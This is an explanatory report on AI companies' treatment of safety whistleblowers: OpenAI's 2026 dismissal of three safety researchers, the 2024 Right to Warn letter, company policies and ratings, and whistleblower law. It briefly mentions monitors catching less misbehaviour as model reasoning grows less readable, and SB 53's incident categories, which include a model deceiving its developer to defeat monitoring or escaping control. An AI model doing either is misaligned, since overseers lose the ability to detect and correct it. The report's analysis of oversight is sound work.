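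Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and his colleague Mikita Balesni also worked on the investigation. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher, helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She and hundreds of other OpenAI employees had also signed a petition for slower AI development. OpenAI dismissed all three researchers around 1 October.

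Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI's head of safety called him into a meeting and told him the company no longer trusted him. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he says he got no details and nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces his post, in which he added that "talking to METR was my job". He believed OpenAI had really fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

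OpenAI gave Balesni a similar explanation in his exit call, saying that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

OpenAI gave Wang a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She replied that OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting work and that its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. The three add in their letter that her inbox mixed the executive's messages with her own, and that when she accidentally opened a sensitive one, she told the executive within minutes.

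OpenAI was less specific in public. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

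### The letter and OpenAI's reply

The three published their letter on 8 October, addressed to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source of The Information's story and said they did not know who was. They also denied working with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. They wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and had checked with his managers throughout. They had heard a rumour about a shared board-level memo, but OpenAI had never put that allegation to them.

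They asked OpenAI to keep its September promise to place independent safety auditors inside the company, and not to use the dismissals as an excuse to reduce METR's access. They also asked it to preserve people's ability to monitor its most advanced models, and not to proceed with developments that weaken that ability further. Finally, they asked it to support open discussion between its safety researchers and outside ones, with clear rules on how staff may work with safety organisations.

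OpenAI replied on 9 October. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the statement. OpenAI's research leaders said a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". They alleged an unspecified but significant breach of trust beyond what the three had described. They said the company generally keeps employment matters private and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". They also promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

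The statement partly met the three requests. OpenAI said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors. It agreed that the whole industry, including OpenAI, needed to commit to preserving people's ability to monitor advanced models, but it did not promise to stop developments that reduce that ability. It said many of its researchers already worked productively with outside organisations, but it set out no rules for doing so. The lack of rules probably matters most to the staff who remain, because they cannot learn from the statement whether they may answer an evaluator's question.

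### The leak investigation

Later in October, the Wall Street Journal reported, in an article carried by Hindustan Times, that OpenAI had opened an inquiry into the leak about Astra's design. In September, its security team questioned Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the messages between Balesni and Greenblatt. On some of the phones, the investigators found chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, that were set to delete messages automatically. OpenAI dismissed the three about a week later.

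Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information, and all three researchers deny sharing any outside the company. Korbak told the Journal that OpenAI had accused him of using "unsanctioned channels". He and Balesni said OpenAI's leaders had cited the disappearing messages as a reason for dismissing them. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but this was not the only reason. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's access to the executive's email in itself, so it is unclear what Wang did wrong.

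Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice across Silicon Valley. If he is right, using them is weak evidence of leaking. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 of 100 employees under suspicion had leaked, and that all 10 used disappearing messages. If 54 of the 90 innocent employees used them too, the chance that a user was a leaker would be 10 in 64, or about 16%, compared with 10% before anyone looked at the phones. But a company may reasonably object to deleted messages even if they don't suggest guilt, because it can no longer check what its staff shared. The deleted messages might also have cleared the researchers.

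### What is agreed, disputed and unknown

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation, that Korbak's job included working with METR, and that Wang had access to an executive's inbox. Korbak confirms that he communicated with Greenblatt on Signal. The two sides disagree about whether any of the three mishandled sensitive information, whether OpenAI's rules were clear, and whether their safety work contributed to the dismissals.

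The researchers' suspicion is understandable, because OpenAI removed three of its most outspoken safety staff on the same day, gave them different reasons and, the researchers say, put nothing in writing. But an honest leak inquiry might have led to the same people, since those who campaigned against less readable designs were likely to know about the designs and had an apparent motive to expose them. Wang's signature on the petition is also unlikely to explain her dismissal by itself, because 394 OpenAI employees signed it.

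Balesni himself has moved between explanations for the firings. Associated Press (2026) reported that in early October he wrote that OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests. After the Journal's article, he said part of him wished it had only been a badly run investigation, made worse by paranoia and lack of sleep.

OpenAI could settle much of this by telling each researcher in writing what information they mishandled and when. It may have reasons not to publish those details, such as employees' privacy, a possible lawsuit or the risk of confirming the secret it wants to protect. Mowshowitz accepts that there may be legal, ethical and practical obstacles. He also suggests that OpenAI may have learned from Aschenbrenner's case, where saying what he had done made the company look worse. None of these reasons explains why OpenAI could not give the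 details privately to the people it dismissed.

It is also unknown who leaked the information about Astra, or what the breach "beyond" the letter was. Neither the letter nor the reports by NPR and the Journal mention severance, a separation agreement, lost equity or a lawsuit. All three employees had joined or rejoined OpenAI in 2025 or later, so if their grants vested over four years, more than half of each grant was unvested when OpenAI dismissed them.

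### Staff who work with outside evaluators

Korbak's job required him to discuss one of OpenAI's most embarrassing failures with people outside the company. Suppose the hypothetical researcher has a similar job, and an evaluator messages her to ask why some records are missing. She replies that a known software fault deleted them. Her reply may be good cooperation or a breach of confidentiality, depending on whether her manager had approved the contact, whether the approval covered that subject and that messaging app, and whether the company had decided to keep the fault confidential. If nobody wrote those decisions down, she and the company can honestly remember them differently.

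Greenblatt's several roles made it harder to tell what staff could share with him. He was examining records for METR, but he had also publicly urged an investigation and drafted a proposal that companies avoid models with less readable reasoning. Balesni says OpenAI authorised him to discuss a similar proposal with Greenblatt, and that he shared a version with company secrets removed. Permission to discuss a proposal does not obviously include permission to send it, and a discussion of policy could easily turn to the investigation. According to the three, OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way. OpenAI may therefore have had clear general rules on sensitive information, as it claims, but no clear rules for this new kind of work.

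An evaluator's own confidentiality agreement does not settle what a lab's employees may tell the evaluator. METR (2026) assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in June under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. Those terms limited what METR could tell the public but did not specify what an OpenAI employee could tell METR. An employee also cannot rely on a carve-out for government agencies, because METR is a private organisation.

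Anthropic announced more explicit terms on 15 October. It gave six METR employees office space and access to internal systems, and encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The arrangement excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge in public without revealing what Anthropic removed.

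A researcher at Anthropic therefore has a much better idea of what she may say. But model architecture is excluded, and that is the kind of information at the centre of the dispute at OpenAI. If a monitor used to catch 90% of a model's misbehaviour and now catches 60%, she can tell METR about the fall, but she might not be allowed to say that a new architecture caused it. METR could then report that supervision had become worse without learning whether the next model would have the same problem.

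OpenAI has continued to work with outsiders since the dismissals. Later in October, OpenAI said it had run a pilot in which METR and Redwood researchers assessed its safety systems from inside the company, and METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings. The pilot is some evidence against the fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR. But Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to third parties, and evaluators working inside the company learn less if employees avoid them.

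Better rules would specify which outsiders an employee may talk to, what she may discuss and which recorded channel she should use, and would designate someone to answer her questions about unclear cases in writing. A record protects her if the company later accuses her of a leak, but it also lets her managers read what she told an outside evaluator, which may deter her from criticising them. In October, METR proposed that AI companies also allow private interviews with staff. An employee could speak more freely in these, but her managers could still guess that she was the source if only she knew a fact that METR had learned.

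## The 2024 Right to Warn letter and the companies' response

On 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI withdrew its threat to vested equity, thirteen AI company employees published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked for a right to raise concerns outside their companies, which was a broader request than METR's proposal two years later for private interviews with staff.

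Eleven of the signatories worked or had worked at OpenAI, and two at Google DeepMind. Of the seven who signed by name, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who worked at DeepMind and had previously been at Anthropic, was the only current employee to sign by name. The six anonymous signatories were four current and two former OpenAI employees. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

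Nanda said he had nothing in particular to warn about at either of his employers, and had signed partly to show that the appeal was not only about OpenAI. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* reproduced Nanda's explanation along with many other reactions. Mowshowitz found it telling that all the current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, but noted that the signatories were a small fraction of everyone who had worked there.

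### The argument for a right to warn

The signatories wrote that the companies have private knowledge of the risks and only weak obligations to share it. They added that the companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight, and that special corporate structures are not enough to change this. OpenAI's nonprofit board had already tested one such structure in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman. He returned within a week.

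The signatories argued that, without effective government oversight, current and former staff were among the few people who could hold the companies to account, but that confidentiality agreements stopped them from doing so. Whistleblower law did not solve the problem, because many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. Some also feared retaliation.

New laws, most notably in California, have since made the letter's premises about the law slightly less accurate, but the rest of its argument still describes the industry fairly well. The argument is weakest in the step from its premises to its conclusion, because staff may be the only people with the evidence and still be poor judges of when to publish it. The signatories also asked the companies for voluntary promises, even though they did not trust them to share information voluntarily.

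Hilton partly answered this second difficulty. He wrote that the public has no good way to tell whether an AI company is keeping its safety commitments, and that an employee who discovers a broken one can turn only to the company. A promise not to punish staff is easier to check, because punished employees will usually know and can say so. Saunders added that the principles were not laws. He expected companies and legislators to work out the details, but thought staff and the public should be able to tell whether a company was broadly following the principles.

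### Casey Newton's complaint

The journalist Casey Newton objected that the signatories had revealed very little. In Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, he noted that Kokotajlo had made only one specific complaint in the New York Times article about the letter. Kokotajlo said some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied.

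Newton accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. This is plausible, but outsiders could not check it, as with Korbak's post. At least one signatory, Nanda, said he had no particular warning to give. The letter is therefore better read as a request for a procedure than as evidence that something had gone wrong at a particular company.

Newton also complained that letters of this kind contain little about what safe development would look like in practice. Confidentiality cannot explain that, since a researcher can describe good testing without revealing how her employer tests. He preferred a 165-page paper published the same day by Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed in April. Even so, Newton concluded that current and former employees should be able to talk about the risks they see.

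### The first principle: no ban on risk-related criticism

The signatories asked each company to promise not to make or enforce any agreement prohibiting "disparagement" or criticism of the company "for risk-related concerns", and not to retaliate against such criticism "by hindering any vested economic benefit".

This second promise covers more than clawbacks. If the hypothetical researcher called her former employer reckless and it then excluded her from a tender offer, it would be hindering her ability to benefit from her 3,000 vested units. But the promise would not cover her 1,800 unvested units if she still worked there and the company dismissed her.

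A company could object that "risk-related" has no clear limits, so a former employee with a grudge could present almost any grievance as a warning. Saunders defines a risk-related concern as an argument that a system is causing harm or could cause it. That definition would cover a complaint about an AI system that selects military targets but not one about a manager's favouritism. Borderline cases would remain, but the company could still answer its critics or sue for defamation.

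### The second principle: an anonymous process

The signatories also wanted a "verifiably anonymous process" through which current and former employees could raise risk-related concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Verifiable anonymity matters because a company's promise not to try to identify anyone does little to reassure an employee who already distrusts it.

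Saunders thought a concern should reach the outside recipients at the same time as the company, so that someone without a conflict of interest could assess it. In his example, an employee's report goes to every board member, to a regulator if relevant, and to a technical expert at a government body with no regulatory power.

OpenAI later made the best objection in its policy on raising concerns. The policy describes assessing and resolving AI safety concerns as often "a high context endeavor", which staff can usually do best in ordinary discussions about research and launches (OpenAI, 2026). An anonymous note that a test was inadequate may leave out why the team chose it, and a regulator is even less likely to know the reason.

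A system that lets the recipient send questions back to the anonymous reporter solves part of this problem. For the rest, Saunders replies that employees who trust the normal channels will use them anyway, so the anonymous process is for those who have reason not to. But even secure software can't hide the identity of a reporter who was one of the few people to see a test result.

### The third principle: open criticism

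The signatories also asked companies to support "a culture of open criticism". Staff would be free to raise risk-related concerns about their company's technology with the public, as well as with the recipients named in the second principle, as long as trade secrets and other intellectual property were "appropriately protected".

Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, replied publicly to the signatories that people at the leading AI companies had always been free to discuss the dangers of AI, with the support of their leaders. He said the one rule was not to break trust by sharing confidential information. If he was right, the third principle was either unnecessary or a request to disclose company secrets.

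Mowshowitz doubted that confidentiality was the only limit on what OpenAI employees said publicly, since he rarely saw them express views as critical as his own. That is weak evidence, because people who choose to work at OpenAI probably think better of it than he does. The letter is better evidence, because four current employees signed it anonymously even though it contained no company secrets.

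The third principle also asked for more than Achiam said staff had. Saunders reads it as covering confidential information that is not a trade secret. In one of his examples, a company invites staff to post each month about how their safety work is going, including what has gone badly. In another, the company does the same but quietly reprimands anyone who posts something negative, so only good news appears. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the two companies apart, so a promise about culture is much harder to check than a promise about contracts.

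### The fourth principle: disclosure after other channels fail

The signatories' most controversial request was that companies not retaliate against staff who "publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed". The request covered all confidential information related to a concern, including trade secrets. They accepted that staff should release no more than necessary and should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed. Until one did, staff "should retain their freedom to report their concerns to the public".

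Achiam called this "obviously crazy". He argued that disclosing an AI company's confidential information could be dangerous even with good intentions, and that the policy would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose it on their own judgment. He also predicted that safety staff would lose influence inside the company, because product teams would stop inviting them to sensitive meetings if they might later sabotage a launch or criticise it in public.

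"Carte blanche" is an exaggeration, given the conditions, but it is closer to accurate for the period before a company had set up an adequate process. The signatories evidently thought no such process existed in June 2024, so staff could have gone to the press immediately, subject only to the request not to disclose more than necessary.

Amanda Askell, who worked at Anthropic, disputed the prediction about meetings. She wrote that colleagues had sought her out for discussions about launches, knowing she might delay or stop one, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Her experience is good evidence that people will tolerate a colleague who objects in a meeting, but weaker evidence that they would tolerate one who might later describe the meeting to a journalist.

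Saunders used two examples to explain how he thought the fourth principle should work. In the first, an employee, Eve, reports a concern through the anonymous process, and company policy allows 30 days for the company to say how it will deal with it. After hearing nothing for 30 days, she talks to a reporter, revealing as little confidential information as possible. In the second, Eve ignores the process and posts an angry message online that includes intellectual property, which he considers a misuse of the principle.

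On this view, the right to go public exists mainly to make companies run the earlier stages properly. Companies have an incentive to design processes that keep everything quiet, and the threat of disclosure counters that incentive. Saunders thinks nobody should ever need to go public if the process is fair and responsive.

His example is easy because the company doesn't answer. If it instead replied on day 29 that its experts had considered the concern and disagreed, Eve and her managers might dispute whether the process had failed. Without someone to settle this, the principle either lets every dissatisfied employee go public or lets the company prevent disclosure just by replying. The independent organisation could decide, since it would already have received the concern, but the signatories did not give it that role.

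Mowshowitz thought companies could not fully implement the fourth principle without doing more harm than good. He doubted any promise not to retaliate would be credible, and suggested that an employee who believes the danger is great enough should break the rules and accept the consequences. But he distinguished between dismissal, loss of equity and a lawsuit, and thought it reasonable to ask companies at least not to sue or blacklist someone for sounding the alarm. Under that compromise, the researcher might lose her job and her $1.8 million in unvested equity, but the company would not sue her.

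This seems a better starting point than the full principle. A company could hardly keep giving secrets to someone who has published them, so it would struggle to keep a promise never to dismiss her. It could much more easily keep a promise not to sue her, and a lawsuit may frighten someone with few savings more than dismissal would.

### What the companies have adopted

When the letter came out, an OpenAI spokeswoman said the company was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", but OpenAI did not accept or reject the four principles. Google declined to comment. The table compares the principles with what the five companies had published or publicly promised by late 2026.

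| | No ban on risk-related criticism | Anonymous process | Open criticism | Disclosure as a last resort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dropped its standard ban in 2024 but kept mutual clauses | Anonymous line run by its compliance team | Encourages internal debate; treats leaks to the media as misconduct | Only where EU law requires it |
| Anthropic | Dropped its standard ban in 2024; allows safety criticism under old agreements | Anonymous line for breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy | No published right to reveal confidential facts | No published commitment |
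| Google DeepMind | Will not enforce its UK ban against people who leave | Reporting channels in Google's code of conduct | UK ban still applies during employment | No published commitment |
| Meta | No published commitment; enforced a clause in 2025 | General reporting line; AI procedure still in development in mid-2026 | No published commitment | No published commitment |
| xAI | No published commitment | No public policy | No published commitment | No published commitment |

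The companies have made the most progress on the first principle, largely because journalists and former staff exposed the old terms. But when OpenAI released Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, from his non-disparagement clause, it did not release him from the duty to keep the clause secret, so he asked the company for permission before speaking about his release.

OpenAI has published the most detailed policy on raising concerns. It started an anonymous reporting line, the Integrity Line, in April 2024, before the letter. In October 2024 it published a three-page policy, which it replaced with a 13-page version on 12 January 2026. The new version has a separate category for AI safety concerns and states that staff are always free to report to outside authorities without notifying the company first.

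Suppose the researcher works at OpenAI and learns that her managers skipped a test required by the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI treats an intentional breach of the framework as misconduct. If she reports one, the company aims to acknowledge her report within two business days, may open an investigation, and normally gives her an update within 30 days. But OpenAI also lists failure to comply with the framework as an example of an AI safety concern. If it puts her report in that category, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information. OpenAI sets no deadline for this review, which it says is not a formal investigation.

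In either case she can stay anonymous, and the company can send questions to her through the line. The signatories wanted a process that led to the board, but her report reaches the board's Safety and Security Committee only if the compliance team or someone above it passes it on. OpenAI assures staff that it cannot see the data that would identify them. The line may well be anonymous, but it is not verifiably anonymous, because OpenAI has not published an independent check.

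OpenAI's position on the third principle differs between its announcement of the new policy and the policy itself. In the announcement, OpenAI distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, which is close to Saunders's distinction, and wrote that confidentiality agreements still prohibit the latter, apart from protected disclosures. In the policy, OpenAI lists any unauthorised disclosure of confidential information as misconduct, including leaks to the media. If the researcher told a reporter about the skipped test, she might reveal no trade secret and still break the policy. OpenAI also lists the use of "non-approved communication channels" as misconduct. Nine months later, it dismissed three researchers in a dispute that partly concerned Signal. The policy gives some support to OpenAI's claim that it had clear rules, although it does not specify which channels were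 approved.

For most staff, OpenAI has not adopted the fourth principle. Its misconduct procedure sets the same 30-day deadline as Saunders's example, but an employee who hears nothing by then gains no right to speak to a reporter. An appendix for staff in the European Union comes closer, explaining that the law may protect a public disclosure if the employee has already reported the matter and nobody took appropriate action in time, if there is an imminent danger to the public, or if the employee reasonably fears retaliation or the destruction of evidence. The European rules show that a conditional right is workable, but in the appendix OpenAI is describing a legal duty and makes no promise of its own.

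Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit that supports people inside AI companies who want to raise concerns, called it partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) because it was limited to breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Such a policy protects employees less when the company weakens its commitments. In 2026, Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause development, so an employee who thinks it should have paused may no longer have a breach to report.

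Google, Meta and xAI have published much less. Meta has a whistleblower policy but shares it only with the people it covers. It was also preparing a procedure for AI risks that would ultimately send reports to an internal governance group, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk. Those executives would presumably have taken part in many of the decisions that staff might want to report. xAI has said its staff may raise imminent threats to public safety with government agencies, but has published no policy explaining how.

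### What the outside ratings add

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index scores each company's whistleblowing policy on 29 items from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' survey answers, and covers evidence up to 3 June. Several items correspond closely to the letter's principles.

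| Item | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NDAs and non-disparagement clauses cannot block safety reports | 9 | 7 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Anonymous two-way reporting | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for reports to outside AI safety bodies and regulators | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for public disclosure as a last resort | 0 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Measures of how well the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
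| Overall | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

Some of these scores are hard to accept, such as OpenAI's 0 for anonymous two-way reporting, which its policy explicitly describes. With full marks on that item, OpenAI's overall score would be about 5.6, level with Google's. The differences between the top three companies are therefore too small to support a ranking.

Google's scores are a more serious problem. The company received 9 for making clear that NDAs and non-disparagement clauses cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing, and 10 for protecting public disclosure. Both scores rest on Google's answers to the institute's survey, because it has no comparable public policy. In October, DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism became public, and by Kirsch's account it had no exception for protected disclosures. Google may have described its general policy accurately, but a new employee in London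 who relied on the high scores would have badly misunderstood her contract.

Survey answers also make it difficult to tell whether policies have improved. In November 2025, Meta scored 2.2 in the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). It was not among the five companies whose answers appear in the institute's accompanying survey, *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Its score more than doubled after it answered the next survey. Meta may have improved its protections in those months, or it may only have told the institute more about them.

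Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several members of its grading panel share its concerns. One of those members, Stuart Russell, endorsed the letter. But the institute, not the panel, scored the 29 items, and its most doubtful scores err in both directions, too harsh on OpenAI and too generous to Google.

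In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI called the new version of OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI company and found that it wholly or partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI had discussed the earlier version with OpenAI's leaders, but they said a revision was already under way.

AIWI's main criticism was that the policy does not make clear whether staff could enforce OpenAI's promises in court. American technology companies usually employ people "at will", meaning they can dismiss them without giving a reason, and that term may override a promise in a policy. AIWI also found no way to appeal a decision and no separate route for complaints about senior leaders. The Future of Life Institute gave OpenAI full marks on the separate route, but AIWI's reading fits the published text better, since OpenAI describes a check for conflicts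 of interest but no such route.

### Whether the channels work

A good whistleblowing policy does not prove that staff can use it safely. AIWI's *AI Companies*, a campaign page urging companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, distinguishes between publishing a policy and publishing its results, such as how many reports the company received and what happened to the people who made them. It lists no AI company that has published results. By comparison, a study of 70 Dutch companies found that 54% published statistics on whistleblowing cases.

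A board could learn things from such figures that it can't learn from a policy. Suppose 40 employees report concerns about AI safety in a year, and 12 of them leave within the next 12 months. If 15% of staff normally leave in a year, the company would expect about six of the 40 to leave. The difference would give the board a reason to investigate, though it would not prove retaliation, because unhappy employees are more likely both to complain and to resign.

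The number of reports is harder to interpret, because a company with none may have no problems or may have staff who are afraid to report them. AIWI cites a study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 American companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to have fewer government fines and lawsuits. Better-run companies may just receive more reports, but the finding is still evidence against treating a lack of reports as a good sign.

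Little evidence is available from inside AI companies. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and found that many did not know about or understand their company's system. One wrote that even asking about it felt uncomfortable. AIWI's page does not say how many people it interviewed, and people who talk to a whistleblowing charity may be unusually distrustful.

AIWI also warns staff that internal whistleblowers account for more than 90% of corporate retaliation cases under American federal whistleblower laws. Most people report internally first, however, so this figure does not show that doing so is more dangerous than going to a regulator. Among those who received awards from the American securities regulator's whistleblower programme, about three-quarters had first reported internally, according to its 2021 report. Comparing the risks would require knowing how many people used each route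 without suffering retaliation.

Another person AIWI surveyed expected a report to bring subtle and indirect consequences rather than dismissal. OpenAI's policy defines retaliation to include isolating someone or singling them out. For certain kinds of complaint, including retaliation and harassment, the company may check on the employee 30 to 45 days after closing the case. The Future of Life Institute looks for at least 12 months of monitoring, and none of the companies scored a point for it. The longer period suits AI companies because they pay staff partly through rounds of equity grants. If the researcher reported a skipped test in February and her manager left her out of the next round in December, a check in April would be too early to detect it.

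## What the law protects and what it leaves out

If the researcher's manager left her out of a round of equity grants because she had reported a skipped test, OpenAI's policy on raising concerns might not give her a claim in court. A statute might, depending on where she works, whether the company broke the law and whom she told. The law protects her most if she tells a public authority that her employer has acted illegally. If she tells a newspaper about something dangerous but legal, American law gives her almost no protection, and British and European law protect her only under strict conditions.

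The Right to Warn letter complained about this gap in 2024. California has since narrowed it, and Illinois will do so from 1 January 2027, but both states mainly protect reports to officials and managers.

### Which clauses are void

In the United States, Rule 21F-17 bars companies from using confidentiality agreements, or threatening to enforce them, to stop someone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) (eCFR, *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*). The rule's main exception covers what lawyers learn while representing clients. The SEC (2011) adopted the rule under the Dodd-Frank Act, which rewards people whose information leads to a successful case and bans retaliation against them.

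Private companies have to obey the rule too. Bishop, in *Does The SEC's Jurisdiction Really Extend To Any Person?*, notes that its opening words, "No person", could apply to anyone. The SEC has enforced it since 2015, often over terms in separation agreements, according to *SEC enforcement actions under exchange act rule 21F-17*. A company can break the rule through wording alone. In the first case, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, although it knew of no employee the statement had stopped from reporting.

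But the rule only helps employees report possible violations of securities law. An employee could report a possible fraud if her company told investors that its model had passed every safety test when it had failed three, but she would struggle to find a securities violation if the company never mentioned the tests to investors. Staff at Anthropic and SpaceX probably have more to report now that those companies are listed, because listed companies must tell investors much more about their risks.

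In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that OpenAI had made employees give up their right to whistleblower rewards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected staff who made protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its exit papers.

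The published exit release supports only part of the complaint, because it had an exception for government agencies. Employees who signed it waived their right to money recovered by an agency, but that waiver might not have applied to SEC whistleblower awards, which the SEC pays from its own fund. An employee reading the release without a lawyer might well have thought it did. The complaint also covered other agreements, which may have been more restrictive. The SEC does not usually confirm its investigations, and no published order against OpenAI appears to have followed.

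The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces American workers' right to organise, has gone further than the SEC in protecting criticism itself. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), it ruled that a Michigan hospital broke the law merely by offering 11 laid-off workers severance in return for broad promises of secrecy and non-disparagement. The board reasoned that such an offer pressed workers to give up their right to discuss their working conditions and help one another.

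An AI researcher could not safely rely on that ruling. The law excludes supervisors, meaning people who can use their own judgment to hire, dismiss, discipline or direct others. A research scientist who manages nobody may qualify for protection, while the head of her team, who probably knows more about why the company skipped a test, does not. The ruling might also be overturned. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing the board's broader reasoning, and in February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on applying it. The board's majority tends to change with the presidency, so an employee should check whether the ruling still stands.

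California Government Code section 12964.5 bars companies from using a separation agreement to stop an employee disclosing "unlawful acts in the workplace". A non-disparagement clause in the agreement must make an exception for such disclosures, and the employee must have at least five business days to consider the agreement. Unlike most whistleblower laws, the section does not limit whom she may tell, so it can help someone who speaks to a newspaper. Its examples are harassment and discrimination, but it also covers other conduct she has reason to believe is unlawful. A court would have to decide whether a false public statement about an AI model happened "in the workplace". The section also lets companies protect trade secrets and other confidential information that does not concern unlawful acts.

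SB 53, California's law on the most advanced AI models, has applied since 1 January 2026. It forbids their developers from making or enforcing any contract that prevents certain employees from reporting a catastrophic danger, or a breach of SB 53, to named authorities. The full text is in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly copied the ban in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

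Section 43J of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 voids a term in a worker's agreement only to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure, according to IBTimes UK. The section therefore overrides only part of DeepMind's lifetime ban on criticism. The European Union's Whistleblower Directive similarly prevents employers from using contracts to remove the rights the directive creates.

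### Which reports the law protects

California's general whistleblower law, Labor Code section 1102.5, protects employees in every industry who report what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that section 1102.5 does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, or reports of dangers that break no law.

SB 53 narrows the second gap in part by making more conduct illegal. It applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith.

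If OpenAI's published framework required a test and its managers skipped it, any of its California employees could now report a breach of state law. Skipping the test would probably have been legal in 2025. But OpenAI writes its own framework, so it could remove the test, publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, and then skip the test without breaking the requirement to follow the framework.

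SB 53 also protects some reports about legal conduct, but only those made by a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include a death after a company loses control of a model, and a model using deception to defeat its developer's monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. LawAI thinks most people whose work relates to AI safety probably qualify. A narrower reading would cover only the team responsible for catastrophic risks, and a court may have to decide. A product engineer who happened to see a failed test would have a much weaker case for being covered.

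The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. That means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. A fall in the value of shares does not count as damage. The model must also do one of three things in the incident:

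- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- escape the control of its developer or user

These conditions exclude some very serious risks. A researcher might believe that a model will help criminals shut down hospital computers and that hundreds of patients could die. If people direct the attack, it falls outside the second category, however many people it kills. The threshold also applies to each incident separately, so a model that could cause ten incidents with 30 deaths each would not pass it. LawAI also worries that staff will be too unsure about the threshold to report anything, since it is hard to estimate how many people a new kind of AI system might harm.

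Without a threshold, an employee who lost an ordinary argument about product safety could take the company's secrets to the state and claim protection. But California could have limited this with the words "specific and substantial danger" alone, as New York does.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the governor signed in December 2025 included a section protecting employees, contractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state's attorney general. An amendment in March 2026 removed that section, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

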